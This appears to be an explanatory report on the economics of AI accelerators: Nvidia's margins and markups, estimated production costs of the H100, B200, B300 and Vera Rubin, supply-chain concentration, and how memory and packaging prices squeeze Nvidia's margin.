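# Nvidia's pricing power, Google's TPUs and the cost of AI computing

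## AI chips, the firms that make them, and what margin and markup mean

AI accelerators are chips that multiply large tables of numbers (matrices) very quickly, and companies use them to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia, which brought out its first GPU in 1999 for video games and opened the chips to other kinds of computing in 2006. Google has its own type, the tensor processing unit, or TPU. Nvidia (2026) reported $216 billion in sales for the fiscal year to January 2026, of which $194 billion came from data centres. In the last quarter of that year, it sold its products for about four times what they cost to supply. Accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, so Nvidia's prices strongly affect what everyone else pays for AI.

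### What an accelerator does, and why AI takes so many

A chip runs a language model as a long series of matrix multiplications. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication or addition of 16-bit numbers as one operation. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but the industry still uses it as a yardstick.

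The chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory, and an H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Dividing its arithmetic speed by this figure gives roughly 300, so the chip must do about 300 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units from sitting idle. A model's weights (its stored numbers) take two bytes each in this format, and each weight goes through one multiplication and one addition for every token, the unit of text a model reads or writes. That is one operation per byte per token, so the chip has to process about 300 tokens together to reach full speed. With a single token, it would run at well under 1% of that speed. Designers therefore place expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor, and the price of memory strongly affects the price of an accelerator.

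AI developers need many chips because large models take so much computing to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing power, estimates that training Grok 4, the largest training run known by mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running at peak speed would need about 16,000 years to do this, and 100,000 of them would need 58 days. In practice it would take longer, because no real workload keeps a chip at its peak. The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

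Running the finished models also takes many chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and about half for serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of that year, up from about 100,000 two years before. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.6 million (the plausible range is 1.0 to 2.5 million) and Anthropic 1.2 million. The world total had passed 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and those chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them.

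### One chip's path from design to frontier lab

Nvidia designs its chips and owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan and, for some designs, Samsung in South Korea print the processor dies onto silicon wafers. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the stacks of HBM into one module, mostly by a TSMC process called CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet do the final assembly and testing, and server makers build the modules into racks. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

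Many of Nvidia's direct customers are these server makers and distributors, which makes its sales figures by country hard to interpret. Nvidia estimated in its *Segment Information* that 76% of the data-centre revenue it booked from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

Those buyers are mainly hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, and neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mostly rent out accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The cloud companies rent the chips out by the hour or under long contracts. The frontier labs at the end of the chain train the most capable models and sell access to them by the token or by subscription. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little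 of the hardware they use.

A TPU also needs processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging, but Google designs it together with Broadcom, an American chip company. In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and a second agreement, which could run through 2031, to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to CGTN's *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026). Google installs most of its TPUs in its own data centres, where its own lab, Google DeepMind, is one of the users. Google therefore fills the roles that Nvidia, a cloud company and a frontier lab fill in Nvidia's supply chain.

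Few firms work at any of these steps. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at most steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Main firms | Leading share | Index |
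|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,400 |
| Leading-edge processor dies | TSMC, Samsung | 92% (Taiwan) | no figure |
| Machines that print those dies | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |

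Akimitsu gives only the leading share for accelerators, which analysts estimate at 86%. Since 86 squared is about 7,400, the index is at least that high. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) likewise describes the main hardware segments as oligopolies with high profit margins. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and a newcomer would also need the know-how to get enough working chips out of each wafer.

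### Margin and markup

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the cost of supplying the product. If P is the price and C the cost, the margin is

m = (P − C)/P.

The markup is the price divided by the cost, P/C. Since m equals 1 − C/P, it follows that C/P = 1 − m, and so

P/C = 1/(1 − m).

A margin of 50% means that the price is twice the cost, and a margin of 75% means four times the cost. The markup rises faster at higher margins. Going from 50% to 55% raises it from 2 to 2.2, while going from 75% to 80% raises it from 4 to 5. If cost stays the same, a company whose margin falls from 75% to 50% has halved its price. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to January 2026, which is where the fourfold markup comes from.

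The margin depends on which costs are counted in C. C excludes research and development, so a price equal to C would leave nothing for designing the next chip. Nvidia's gross margin for the whole fiscal year was 71.1%, but its operating income was about 60% of sales, and the difference of eleven points paid for research, sales and administration. C does include losses on chips that can't be sold. New export rules left Nvidia with unsellable H20 chips, a model for the Chinese market, and the resulting $4.5 billion charge cut that year's margin by about two points. The margin also depends on whether the calculation covers the chip alone or everything the company ships. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80% on the chip module itself, a fivefold markup, excluding the cost of servers and racks.

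Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' profits, because TSMC and the memory makers also charge markups. Akimitsu recalls the economist Joseph Spengler's old result that a chain of monopolies, each selling to the next, charges more and produces less than one integrated firm would. Suppose a component costs $25 to make and each monopolist in the chain maximizes its profit by charging twice its cost. The component maker charges $50 and the chip designer charges $100, whereas a single firm doing both jobs would charge $50. A company that designs its own accelerator can avoid the chip designer's markup, but it still pays the markups of firms further up the chain.

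### How high a markup can a seller charge?

Economists tie the markup to the price elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. By a rule that goes back to Abba Lerner's work in 1934, a firm that is free to choose its output makes the most profit where

(P − marginal cost)/P = 1/elasticity.

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. If it is close to C, the left-hand side is the gross margin, and a margin of 75% corresponds to an elasticity of 1.33. At that elasticity, a 1% price rise brings in an extra 1% of revenue on the chips that still sell, but it loses 1.33% of sales. Each lost sale would have earned 75% of its price, so the loss is 1.33% times 0.75, which is also 1%. The gain and loss cancel, so the firm has no reason to change its price. With an elasticity of 2 the best margin would be 50%, and with an elasticity of 4 it would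 be 25%.

The harder it is for buyers to go elsewhere, the more a seller can charge above cost. A cloud company that cannot replace Nvidia's chips this year may be able to design its own in four years. A seller that worries about this may charge less today than the rule would allow, so calculating the elasticity directly from its accounts could give the wrong answer.

### Market power and scarcity rent

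The rule also assumes that the firm can make as many chips as it likes. If there is not enough HBM or packaging to go round, the price rises until demand has shrunk to fit the supply, and some of the margin exists only because of the shortage. One can add this to the rule. Let s be the extra profit the firm would make if it could get the parts for one more chip. Then, with e for the elasticity,

m = 1/e + s/P.

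The term 1/e measures market power, which a firm has when buyers lack a good substitute for its product. The term s/P is scarcity rent, profit that exists because supply cannot expand quickly. A shortage of memory or packaging limits the supply of every accelerator that uses them, so it raises the prices of rival chips as well as Nvidia's.

A chip's margin alone does not show whether its price would fall if the industry could make more chips. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a margin of 75%. If the elasticity of demand is 1.33, all of the margin comes from market power. More packaging lines at TSMC would leave the price at $100, because the seller is already making as many chips as it wants to. If the elasticity is 4, market power accounts for 25 points of the margin and scarcity for the other 50. Once the industry can make all the chips that buyers want, the price falls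 to about $33 and the margin to 25%, assuming the elasticity and the cost stay the same.

The two cases also differ in what happens when a supplier raises its prices. A seller with market power and no shortage passes on at least part of the increase. In a shortage, the price is already as high as it can go without leaving chips unsold, so the increase comes out of the seller's margin. If memory makers pushed the cost of the $100 chip from $25 to $50, the margin would fall from 75% to 50% and the buyer would still pay $100. The memory makers would take $25 of the chip designer's $50 scarcity rent on each chip. So Nvidia's margin can fall without computing power becoming cheaper. Component makers are already collecting some of this rent. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that Microsoft expected to invest $190 billion in one fiscal year, including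 about $25 billion to cover higher component prices.

Market shares do not show which case applies. Akimitsu finds real bottlenecks in packaging and memory, but also cites other economists' warnings that high concentration can come from efficient firms winning customers, and that markups estimated from company accounts rest on strong assumptions. Better evidence would be whether prices fall when supply expands, and whether buyers turn down other chips they could get. The two sources of profit can also reinforce each other. Nvidia places orders it cannot cancel, and sometimes pays premiums or deposits, to secure parts in advance. While the supply of those parts is fixed, rivals cannot get what Nvidia has reserved, so a shortage hurts them more than it hurts Nvidia.

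### Best hardware, market share and markup

"Staying ahead" could mean that Nvidia keeps making the best hardware, keeps its market share, or keeps its markup, and it could do one of these without the others.

The most Nvidia can charge for a chip depends on its rivals' prices as well as its lead in hardware. Suppose Nvidia's chip costs $25 to supply and does twice the work of a rival chip that sells for $40. Ignoring power use and the effort of switching, a buyer with free access to both will pay Nvidia up to $80, a markup of 3.2. If the rival cuts its price to $20, Nvidia can charge no more than $40, and its markup falls to 1.6 even though its chip still does twice the work.

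A firm's market share and its markup can also move independently. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If a market triples, a firm whose share drops from 86% to 60% still sells about twice as much as before, and it need not cut its price if its rivals have sold everything they can make. Its markup could also fall while its share holds, either because it cuts prices to keep that share or because its suppliers take a larger part of the revenue while its prices stay the same.

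Nvidia's largest customers can put pressure on all three. In its annual report, Nvidia lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft as competitors because they design their own accelerators, but it also says that Google and Amazon plan major purchases of its GPUs through 2027. Nvidia names Anthropic as a new source of orders too, while Anthropic is also set to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Broadcom's filing.

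## What an Nvidia chip costs to make and what it sells for

Nvidia does not publish what any single chip costs to make and rarely states a price, so outsiders have to estimate both. Working part by part, Epoch AI estimated that the B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU that Nvidia released in late 2024, costs about $6,400 to make.

| Part | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
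| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts | $500 | 8% |

The other costs are mainly for the circuit board, the power-delivery hardware, and the final assembly and testing of the module. The two processor dies cost less than a third as much as the memory.

### How Epoch AI reached $6,400

The dies come on wafers 300 millimetres in diameter, which Epoch AI assumes cost $17,000 each. A B200 die covers about 800 square millimetres, so roughly 62 fit on a wafer, but many are defective. Epoch AI estimates that 60% most likely work, with a range of 40% to 70%. At 60%, a wafer gives 37 good dies at about $460 each, or $920 for the pair that a B200 needs. At 40%, the pair would cost about $1,370. The wafer price matters much less, since an extra $1,000 per wafer would add only about $54 to the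 cost of a pair.

At $15 a gigabyte, 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cost $2,880. Epoch AI allows a range of $14 to $17 a gigabyte because memory makers negotiate separately with each customer, and the price depends on the volume and length of the contract.

Packaging is harder, because TSMC does not publish a price for packaging one chip. Epoch AI therefore worked down from TSMC's revenue. Let R be everything TSMC earns from advanced packaging. Then

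packaging cost per chip = R × c × n × k / N.

Here c is the share of R that comes from CoWoS (70% to 85%), n is Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity (63% to 70%), and N is the number of Blackwell chips (4.5 to 5.0 million). The formula includes the factor k (1.0 to 1.3) because analysts measure capacity in wafers, and TSMC probably charges more per wafer for Nvidia's large, complicated packages than for simpler ones. Epoch AI also assumes that packaging costs 25% to 40% more for Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the chip.

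The $1,100 can be checked against a later model by Epoch AI, which uses a price of $17,000 for a wafer of CoWoS-L, the type of packaging Blackwell needs. At that price, $1,100 per chip would mean about 15 good packages per wafer. The dies and eight memory stacks of one B200 cover about 2,600 square millimetres, so 15 sets would fill a little over half of the wafer. That is plausible, since large rectangles fit badly on a circle.

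The last big item is waste. When a finished package fails its test, nobody can recover the dies and memory inside it. If D is the cost of the dies, H the cost of the memory and y the share of packages that pass, the dies and memory in each working chip really cost

(D + H)/y.

Epoch AI puts the packaging yield, y, between 65% and 95%. At the midpoint of 80%, failed packages add $950 per working chip to the cost of dies and memory, raising it from $3,800 to $4,750. The packaging cost needs no correction because Epoch AI already divided it by the number of good packages. The other parts need none either, because they are added after the packages are tested.

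Epoch AI then ran a Monte Carlo simulation to see how much the total could vary. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input from within its range, adds up the cost, and repeats this many times. For die yield and memory price, it picks values near the most likely figure most often and values at the ends of the range hardly ever. The resulting range for the total is $5,700 to $7,300, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales.

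Packaging yield affects the result most. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values, except that for the packaging bill it sets c, n, k and N to their extremes together.

| Input | Range | Cost of a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | 95% to 65% | $5,600 to $7,400 |
| Packaging bill | $800 to $1,500 | $6,000 to $6,800 |
| Die yield | 70% to 40% | $6,200 to $6,900 |
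| Memory price per gigabyte | $14 to $17 | $6,100 to $6,800 |

The packaging yield is now probably in the upper part of the range. Early Blackwell packages failed often, but a design change fixed the main problem by late 2024. In Epoch AI's later model, yields improve through 2025 but remain below the 95% to 99% that TSMC gets with its older process. At a yield of 90%, the cost of waste would fall to about $420 per chip, and the B200 would cost about $5,800 to make if memory prices stayed the same.

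### The markup on the chip alone

In March 2024, before the B200 went on sale, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At $30,000, the margin on a chip that costs $6,400 is

(30,000 − 6,400)/30,000 = 79%,

and the markup is 4.7. At $40,000, the margin is 84% and the markup 6.3. The uncertainty about cost widens this further. A $7,300 chip that sells for $30,000 has a markup of 4.1, and a $5,700 chip that sells for $40,000 has a markup of 7.

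The lower half of Huang's price range looks more likely. Analysts at the bank HSBC estimated $60,000 to $70,000 for a "superchip", a board with two Blackwell GPUs and one ordinary processor, which comes to at most $35,000 per GPU. Shipment figures also suggest lower prices. Epoch AI estimates GPU shipments by dividing Nvidia's revenue by average prices, and it arrived at 2.5 million Blackwells through October 2025, not counting China. Huang put the number at 3 million. Epoch AI had assumed $33,000 to $42,000 for most B200s and more for Blackwell Ultra. Average prices about 15% lower would close the gap, though it could also have other causes, such as a larger share of cheaper models. At $32,000, the margin is 80% and the price is five times the production cost.

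### Why Nvidia's reported margin is lower

Nvidia's reported gross margin of 75% is below even the 79% margin at the bottom of Huang's price range. The main reason is that most Blackwell revenue comes from eight-GPU boards, and from trays and racks that combine GPUs with ordinary processors, switches, cables and other parts. Nvidia buys many of these parts from other companies and probably earns a lower margin on them than on its own GPUs.

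Epoch AI collected estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 B200s, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. If Nvidia collects $35,000 per GPU for the chip and $10,000 for the hardware around it, and that hardware costs Nvidia $5,000, the margin is 82% on the chip and 50% on the rest. On the whole package, Nvidia spends $11,400 and takes in $45,000, a margin of 75%. The real split is secret, but in this example a modest amount of lower-margin hardware is enough to explain the gap. When Dell or Supermicro assembles a server, it can also buy the ordinary parts itself, in which case Nvidia records neither their cost nor the revenue from them.

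Nvidia's accounts also include costs that a parts list leaves out, such as shipping, warranty repairs and chips it cannot sell. Nvidia spent about $62 billion on supplying its products in the year to January 2026 (28.9% of $216 billion in sales). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's accelerators used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, when memory made up about 60% of the component bill across the four big American chip designers. At that share, all the components of Nvidia's accelerators cost roughly $40 billion, and some of those were still in stock when the year ended. At least a third of Nvidia's supply costs therefore went on other things, including its gaming products.

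Neither margin includes research spending. Nvidia spent 11% of its revenue, or $24 billion, on research, sales and administration. Spread over five million chips, about the Blackwell output that Epoch AI assumed, that is nearly $5,000 each. This figure is too high because Nvidia also sells other products, but it suggests that designing and selling a B200 costs almost as much as making it. Including the full $5,000 in the cost would reduce the markup to between 2.6 and 3.5. Nvidia has to recover its research spending to stay in business, but that spending does not rise when it sells one more chip, so it is not part of the marginal cost used in Lerner's rule.

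Epoch AI's $6,400 figure also leaves out the storage, networking, cooling, buildings and land that a buyer needs, so one cannot use it to work out what a data centre would cost if Nvidia sold its chips at cost.

### The H100 had an even higher markup

Nvidia earned a higher gross margin on the H100, its main AI chip from 2023 until Blackwell replaced it. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put that margin above 85%, which means the H100 sold for more than 6.7 times what it cost to make. SemiAnalysis put the average price at $24,000, so the chip must have cost less than $3,600.

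Epoch AI's figures suggest that the H100 cost even less to make. It estimates that the H200, the same chip with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, cost $3,480, and that the extra memory accounts for about $1,000 of this, which leaves roughly $2,500 for the H100. Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of this generation outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that H100s sold for $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. At $20,000 to $25,000, the price would be 8 to 10 times the cost of making the chip.

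Nvidia's percentage margin is lower on the B200 than on the H100, but its profit per chip is probably higher. The B200 costs about $3,900 more to make, mostly because it has 2.4 times as much memory and needs two large dies. Nvidia made about $22,500 on an H100 at the average price, and it makes $23,600 on a B200 even at the bottom of Huang's price range. Patel and his co-authors thought Nvidia could have charged more for the B200.

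### Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin

The cost of Blackwell Ultra, or the B300, can be roughly estimated from the B200's. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, 96 more than the B200. At $15 a gigabyte, the extra memory would add $1,440, or $1,800 after allowing for packaging losses at a yield of 80%. More expensive packaging adds another $300 to $400, bringing the total to about $8,500 per GPU. The investment bank Morgan Stanley puts the GPUs in a B300 rack at around $2.5 million, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. That is about $35,000 per GPU, or 4.1 times the estimated cost. Epoch AI's price range for the B300 as part of a larger system, $38,000 to $49,000, would be 4.5 to 5.8 times the cost.

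Many of the "costs" reported in the press for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are really prices. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* gives $7.8 million as the cost of building one rack of 72 GPUs. According to the article, this is Morgan Stanley's estimate of what a hyperscaler would pay, and it includes Nvidia's selling price of $55,000 for each GPU. Another bank, Bernstein, expects the rack to reach $9.1 million, as Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. The $21 million in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* is also a selling price, for a later and larger system.

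Estimates of what Vera Rubin costs Nvidia are scarcer and less consistent. The brokerage GF Securities puts the parts for a rack at $2.1 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026). At Morgan Stanley's price of $7.8 million, a rack would sell for 3.7 times the cost of its parts, a margin of 73%, which is close to what Nvidia reports for the whole company. The match may be a coincidence, because TrendForce's figures appear to conflict. It says memory makes up about 29% of the $2.1 million in the original design, but it also puts the processors' memory alone at $1.2 million, which would be 57%.

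Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the cost of a superchip, again two GPUs and one ordinary processor, at $38,902. Memory accounts for $24,297 of this, with $19,355 for the processor's memory and $4,943 for HBM. But $4,943 covers the HBM for only one of the two GPUs. If the total also leaves out the second GPU's HBM, each GPU costs about $12,200, counting half of the processor and the board but not the processor's memory. If the total is right and only the memory subtotal is wrong, each GPU costs about $9,800. A price of $55,000 would be between 4.5 and 5.6 times the cost, much the same as for the B200.

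These figures all depend on the price of memory. The $4,943 works out at about $17 a gigabyte. Bernstein expects HBM4, the type that Rubin uses, to cost $53 a gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the memory in one GPU would cost about $15,300, more than twice what an entire B200 costs to make. Bernstein thinks Nvidia will pass the increase on to its customers. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, 卜's item-by-item account of Bernstein's estimate, lists $1.09 million of HBM per rack separately from the GPUs at $55,000 each. If Nvidia does charge for the memory separately, $55,000 is not the price of a complete chip, and the markups above are too low.

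### How far to trust outside estimates

Nvidia's accounts allow one good check on estimates of this kind. The $4.5 billion charge for unsellable H20 chips included a $1.9 billion write-off of stock. Companies value their stock at what it cost to make, so dividing the write-off by the number of chips gives the cost of each. Independent reports put the number at 600,000 to 700,000, which makes $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. Epoch AI had estimated the H20's cost from its parts, and dividing $1.9 billion by that estimate gives the same range for the number of chips. This is good evidence that the method works for Nvidia's older chips. It is little help in checking the most uncertain input for the B200, Blackwell's packaging yield, because the H20 uses the older and more reliable packaging process.

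The range of $5,700 to $7,300 may also be too narrow. In a simulation that draws each input separately, a high memory price often comes with a good yield, so the errors partly cancel. They would not cancel if the analysts who estimated the inputs had all erred in the same direction. A B200 would cost about $4,900 to make if every input took its most favorable value, and about $9,100 if every input took its least favorable. More detailed models exist, but outsiders cannot easily check them. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells its parts list for the Vera Rubin rack to clients.

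Even large errors in the cost estimates would leave the B200's markup high. At a price of $35,000, the chip's margin would fall to 75% only if it cost $8,750 to make, 37% more than Epoch AI's estimate. At a cost of $9,100, the top of the widest range, the price would still be 3.8 times the cost. The price affects the markup about as much as the cost does, and it is just as secret because large customers negotiate their own discounts. For Vera Rubin, outside estimates are good enough to show that Nvidia planned a similar markup, but not whether it will get one. That depends on what Nvidia pays for HBM4 and how much of that cost it can pass on to customers.

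## How memory and factory capacity squeeze Nvidia's margin

Nvidia kept its gross margin close to 75% for most of 2026, but it expects more expensive memory to lower it. In August it forecast a margin of 74% for the quarter to October, 71.5% for the quarter to January 2027, and 72.5% for fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* also attributes the decline to the sharp rise in memory prices. At 71.5%, Nvidia would sell its products for 3.5 times what they cost to supply, compared with 4 times at 75%.

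### Nvidia's margin since 2023

The table below gives Nvidia's gross margin for each quarter under American accounting rules.

| Fiscal year | Quarter to April | Quarter to July | Quarter to October | Quarter to January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 64.6% | 70.1% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| 2025 | 78.4% | 75.1% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| 2026 | 60.5% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| 2027 | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 71% to 72% (forecast) |

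The markup rose from 2.8 in early 2023 to 4.6 a year later, when demand for the H100 far exceeded supply. The margin then fell as Nvidia moved to Blackwell, which costs more to make and whose first packages often failed. It dropped to 60.5% in the quarter to April 2025, mostly because of a $4.5 billion charge for unsellable H20 chips. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 70.7%, based on figures from Nvidia (2026).

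By October 2025 the margin had recovered to 73.4%, according to Nvidia (2025). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said then that input costs were rising but that the company was working to hold its margin in the mid-seventies. It did so for the next four quarters. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported 74.8%, or 74.9% excluding some small acquisition costs. That was almost a percentage point above its August forecast because of a more profitable mix of products, according to East Money's Chinese transcript of the November earnings call.

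The better result did not change the outlook much. Nvidia forecast a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter in the press release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, told investors that quarter would be the low point and the margin would be 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. Such forecasts have been fairly reliable. In February 2026, for example, Nvidia forecast 74.9% for the following quarter and then reported exactly that.

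Some of the decline could be a temporary cost of launching Vera Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments. Nvidia's margin also fell when it launched Blackwell. But the company expects to regain only about one point of margin in fiscal 2028, so it seems to think most of the extra cost will last.

### Why memory makers can charge more

Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of this increase came from putting more memory on each chip. A B300, for example, has 3.6 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as an H100.

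The price of memory is now the bigger worry. Epoch AI assumed about $15 a gigabyte for the B200's memory, while the bank Bernstein expects the HBM4 in Vera Rubin to cost $53 a gigabyte in 2027. If memory makers had only broken even at $15 and HBM4 cost the same to make, their gross margin at $53 would be 72%, about the same as Nvidia's. HBM4 is more complicated, but even if it cost twice as much to make, the margin would be 43%.

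The memory makers were already very profitable before 2026. SK Hynix's operating margin was 58% in the last quarter of 2025. Micron's gross margin was 56% in the quarter to November 2025, and it forecast about 67% for the next quarter. These figures cover all the memory the two companies sell, including ordinary memory for computers and phones, so they do not show what either earns on HBM.

Memory makers are in a strong position because Nvidia can't sell an accelerator without memory. Each B200 carries about $2,900 of memory, and Nvidia sells the chip for perhaps $32,000. At that selling price, Nvidia could pay more than $120 a gigabyte for memory before it lost money on each chip. Competition between SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron keeps the price well below that limit, but when all three are selling everything they can make, none gains much by undercutting the others.

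Nvidia has some bargaining power of its own because it buys so much. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia bought $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, equal to about 39% of what it spent on supplying all its products in the year to January 2026. A memory maker that lost Nvidia's orders would have to find other customers for a large part of its HBM. Nvidia also works with its suppliers on future designs, and in August 2026 it announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix to develop new memory. The partnership may give Nvidia early access to that memory, but it does not guarantee a low price.

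### TSMC could take more of the margin

TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge processor dies and does most of the advanced packaging, so in principle it could charge Nvidia far more than it does. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia pays TSMC about $2,000 for the dies and packaging of each B200, or 6% of a selling price of $32,000. Allowing for failed packages, a 10% increase in TSMC's prices would add a little over $200 to the cost of each chip and lower Nvidia's margin on it by less than a percentage point. If TSMC doubled its prices, each chip would cost Nvidia about $8,650 to make instead of $6,400, and the margin would fall from 80% to 73%.

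TSMC already earns a high gross margin, which was 62% in the last quarter of 2025. It may be charging less than it could so that customers keep designing chips for its factories. Moving a design to Samsung or Intel takes years, but a very large price increase would give Nvidia a reason to start. TSMC also has to decide how many factories to build long before it knows the demand for chips, and customers that trust its prices are more likely to commit to orders in advance.

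Nvidia is trying to increase the supply of chip packaging. In November 2026 it announced plans to expand manufacturing with Amkor and Siliconware, which package chips, and Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which make the boards inside the packages. TechPowerUp also lists King Yuan Electronics, which tests chips. More suppliers at these steps would ease shortages and weaken TSMC's hold on packaging, but none of them makes leading-edge dies or HBM.

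### What a price increase does to the margin

A company's margin can fall without any loss of pricing power. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, and memory accounts for half of that cost. If memory prices rise by 50%, the cost rises by $6.25 to $31.25. At an unchanged price of $100, the margin falls from 75% to 68.75%.

If the seller raises its price to $106.25, it passes on the whole increase and still makes $75 on each sale. Yet its margin is only

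75/106.25 = 70.6%.

To get back to 75%, it would have to charge $125 and make $93.75 on each sale. In general, if the cost rises by ΔC, holding the margin at m requires a price increase of

ΔP = ΔC/(1 − m).

To keep its margin at 75%, Nvidia has to raise its price by $4 for every extra dollar of cost. The table below shows the same calculation for larger increases in the price of memory.

| Memory price increase | New cost | Margin at $100 | Price that keeps the $75 profit | Margin at that price | Price for a 72.5% margin | Price for a 75% margin |
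|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $31.25 | 68.75% | $106.25 | 70.6% | $113.64 | $125 |
| 100% | $37.50 | 62.5% | $112.50 | 66.7% | $136.36 | $150 |
| 200% | $50.00 | 50% | $125.00 | 60% | $181.82 | $200 |

Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 therefore implies that it will raise prices, unless its costs rise very little. When its margin falls from 75% to 72.5%, costs go from 25 cents to 27.5 cents of each dollar of sales, which means they have risen 10% more than prices. If memory prices rose by 50% in the example, Nvidia would need to raise its prices by about 14% to reach that margin, and its profit per product would increase. If memory prices tripled, roughly what Bernstein's forecast for HBM4 implies, it would need to raise its prices by more than 80%. Nvidia may therefore have contracts for memory at well below $53 a gigabyte.

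The forecast for the quarter to January looks more like the case in which the seller keeps the same profit in dollars. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so weekly figures give a fairer comparison than totals. Nvidia's forecasts imply that weekly sales will grow from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion and weekly supply costs from $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion. Gross profit would stay at about $6.6 billion a week. The number and mix of products Nvidia sells will also change, so these figures don't directly show a price increase.

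How much a seller should raise its price depends on how many sales it would lose. Take the 50% rise in memory prices again, and suppose the seller can make as many chips as it likes and sold 100 of them before the increase. With the elasticity of 1.33 that Lerner's rule gives for a 75% margin, it would now earn:

| Price | Chips sold | Margin | Total gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 68.75% | $6,875 |
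| $106.25 | 92 | 70.6% | $6,918 |
| $125 | 74 | 75% | $6,962 |

The highest price earns the most, but only by about 1%, and the seller loses a quarter of its customers' orders by charging it. A company that wants to discourage its customers from designing their own chips could easily prefer to charge less and let its margin fall, even though it could have kept it at 75%.

### Nvidia has more orders than it can fill

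Nvidia cannot currently make as many chips as it wants. In August, Kress said sales could double in the next fiscal year with enough supply, but Nvidia was forecasting growth of 70%. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the shortfall at roughly $100 billion. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75%, partly because its suppliers could provide more.

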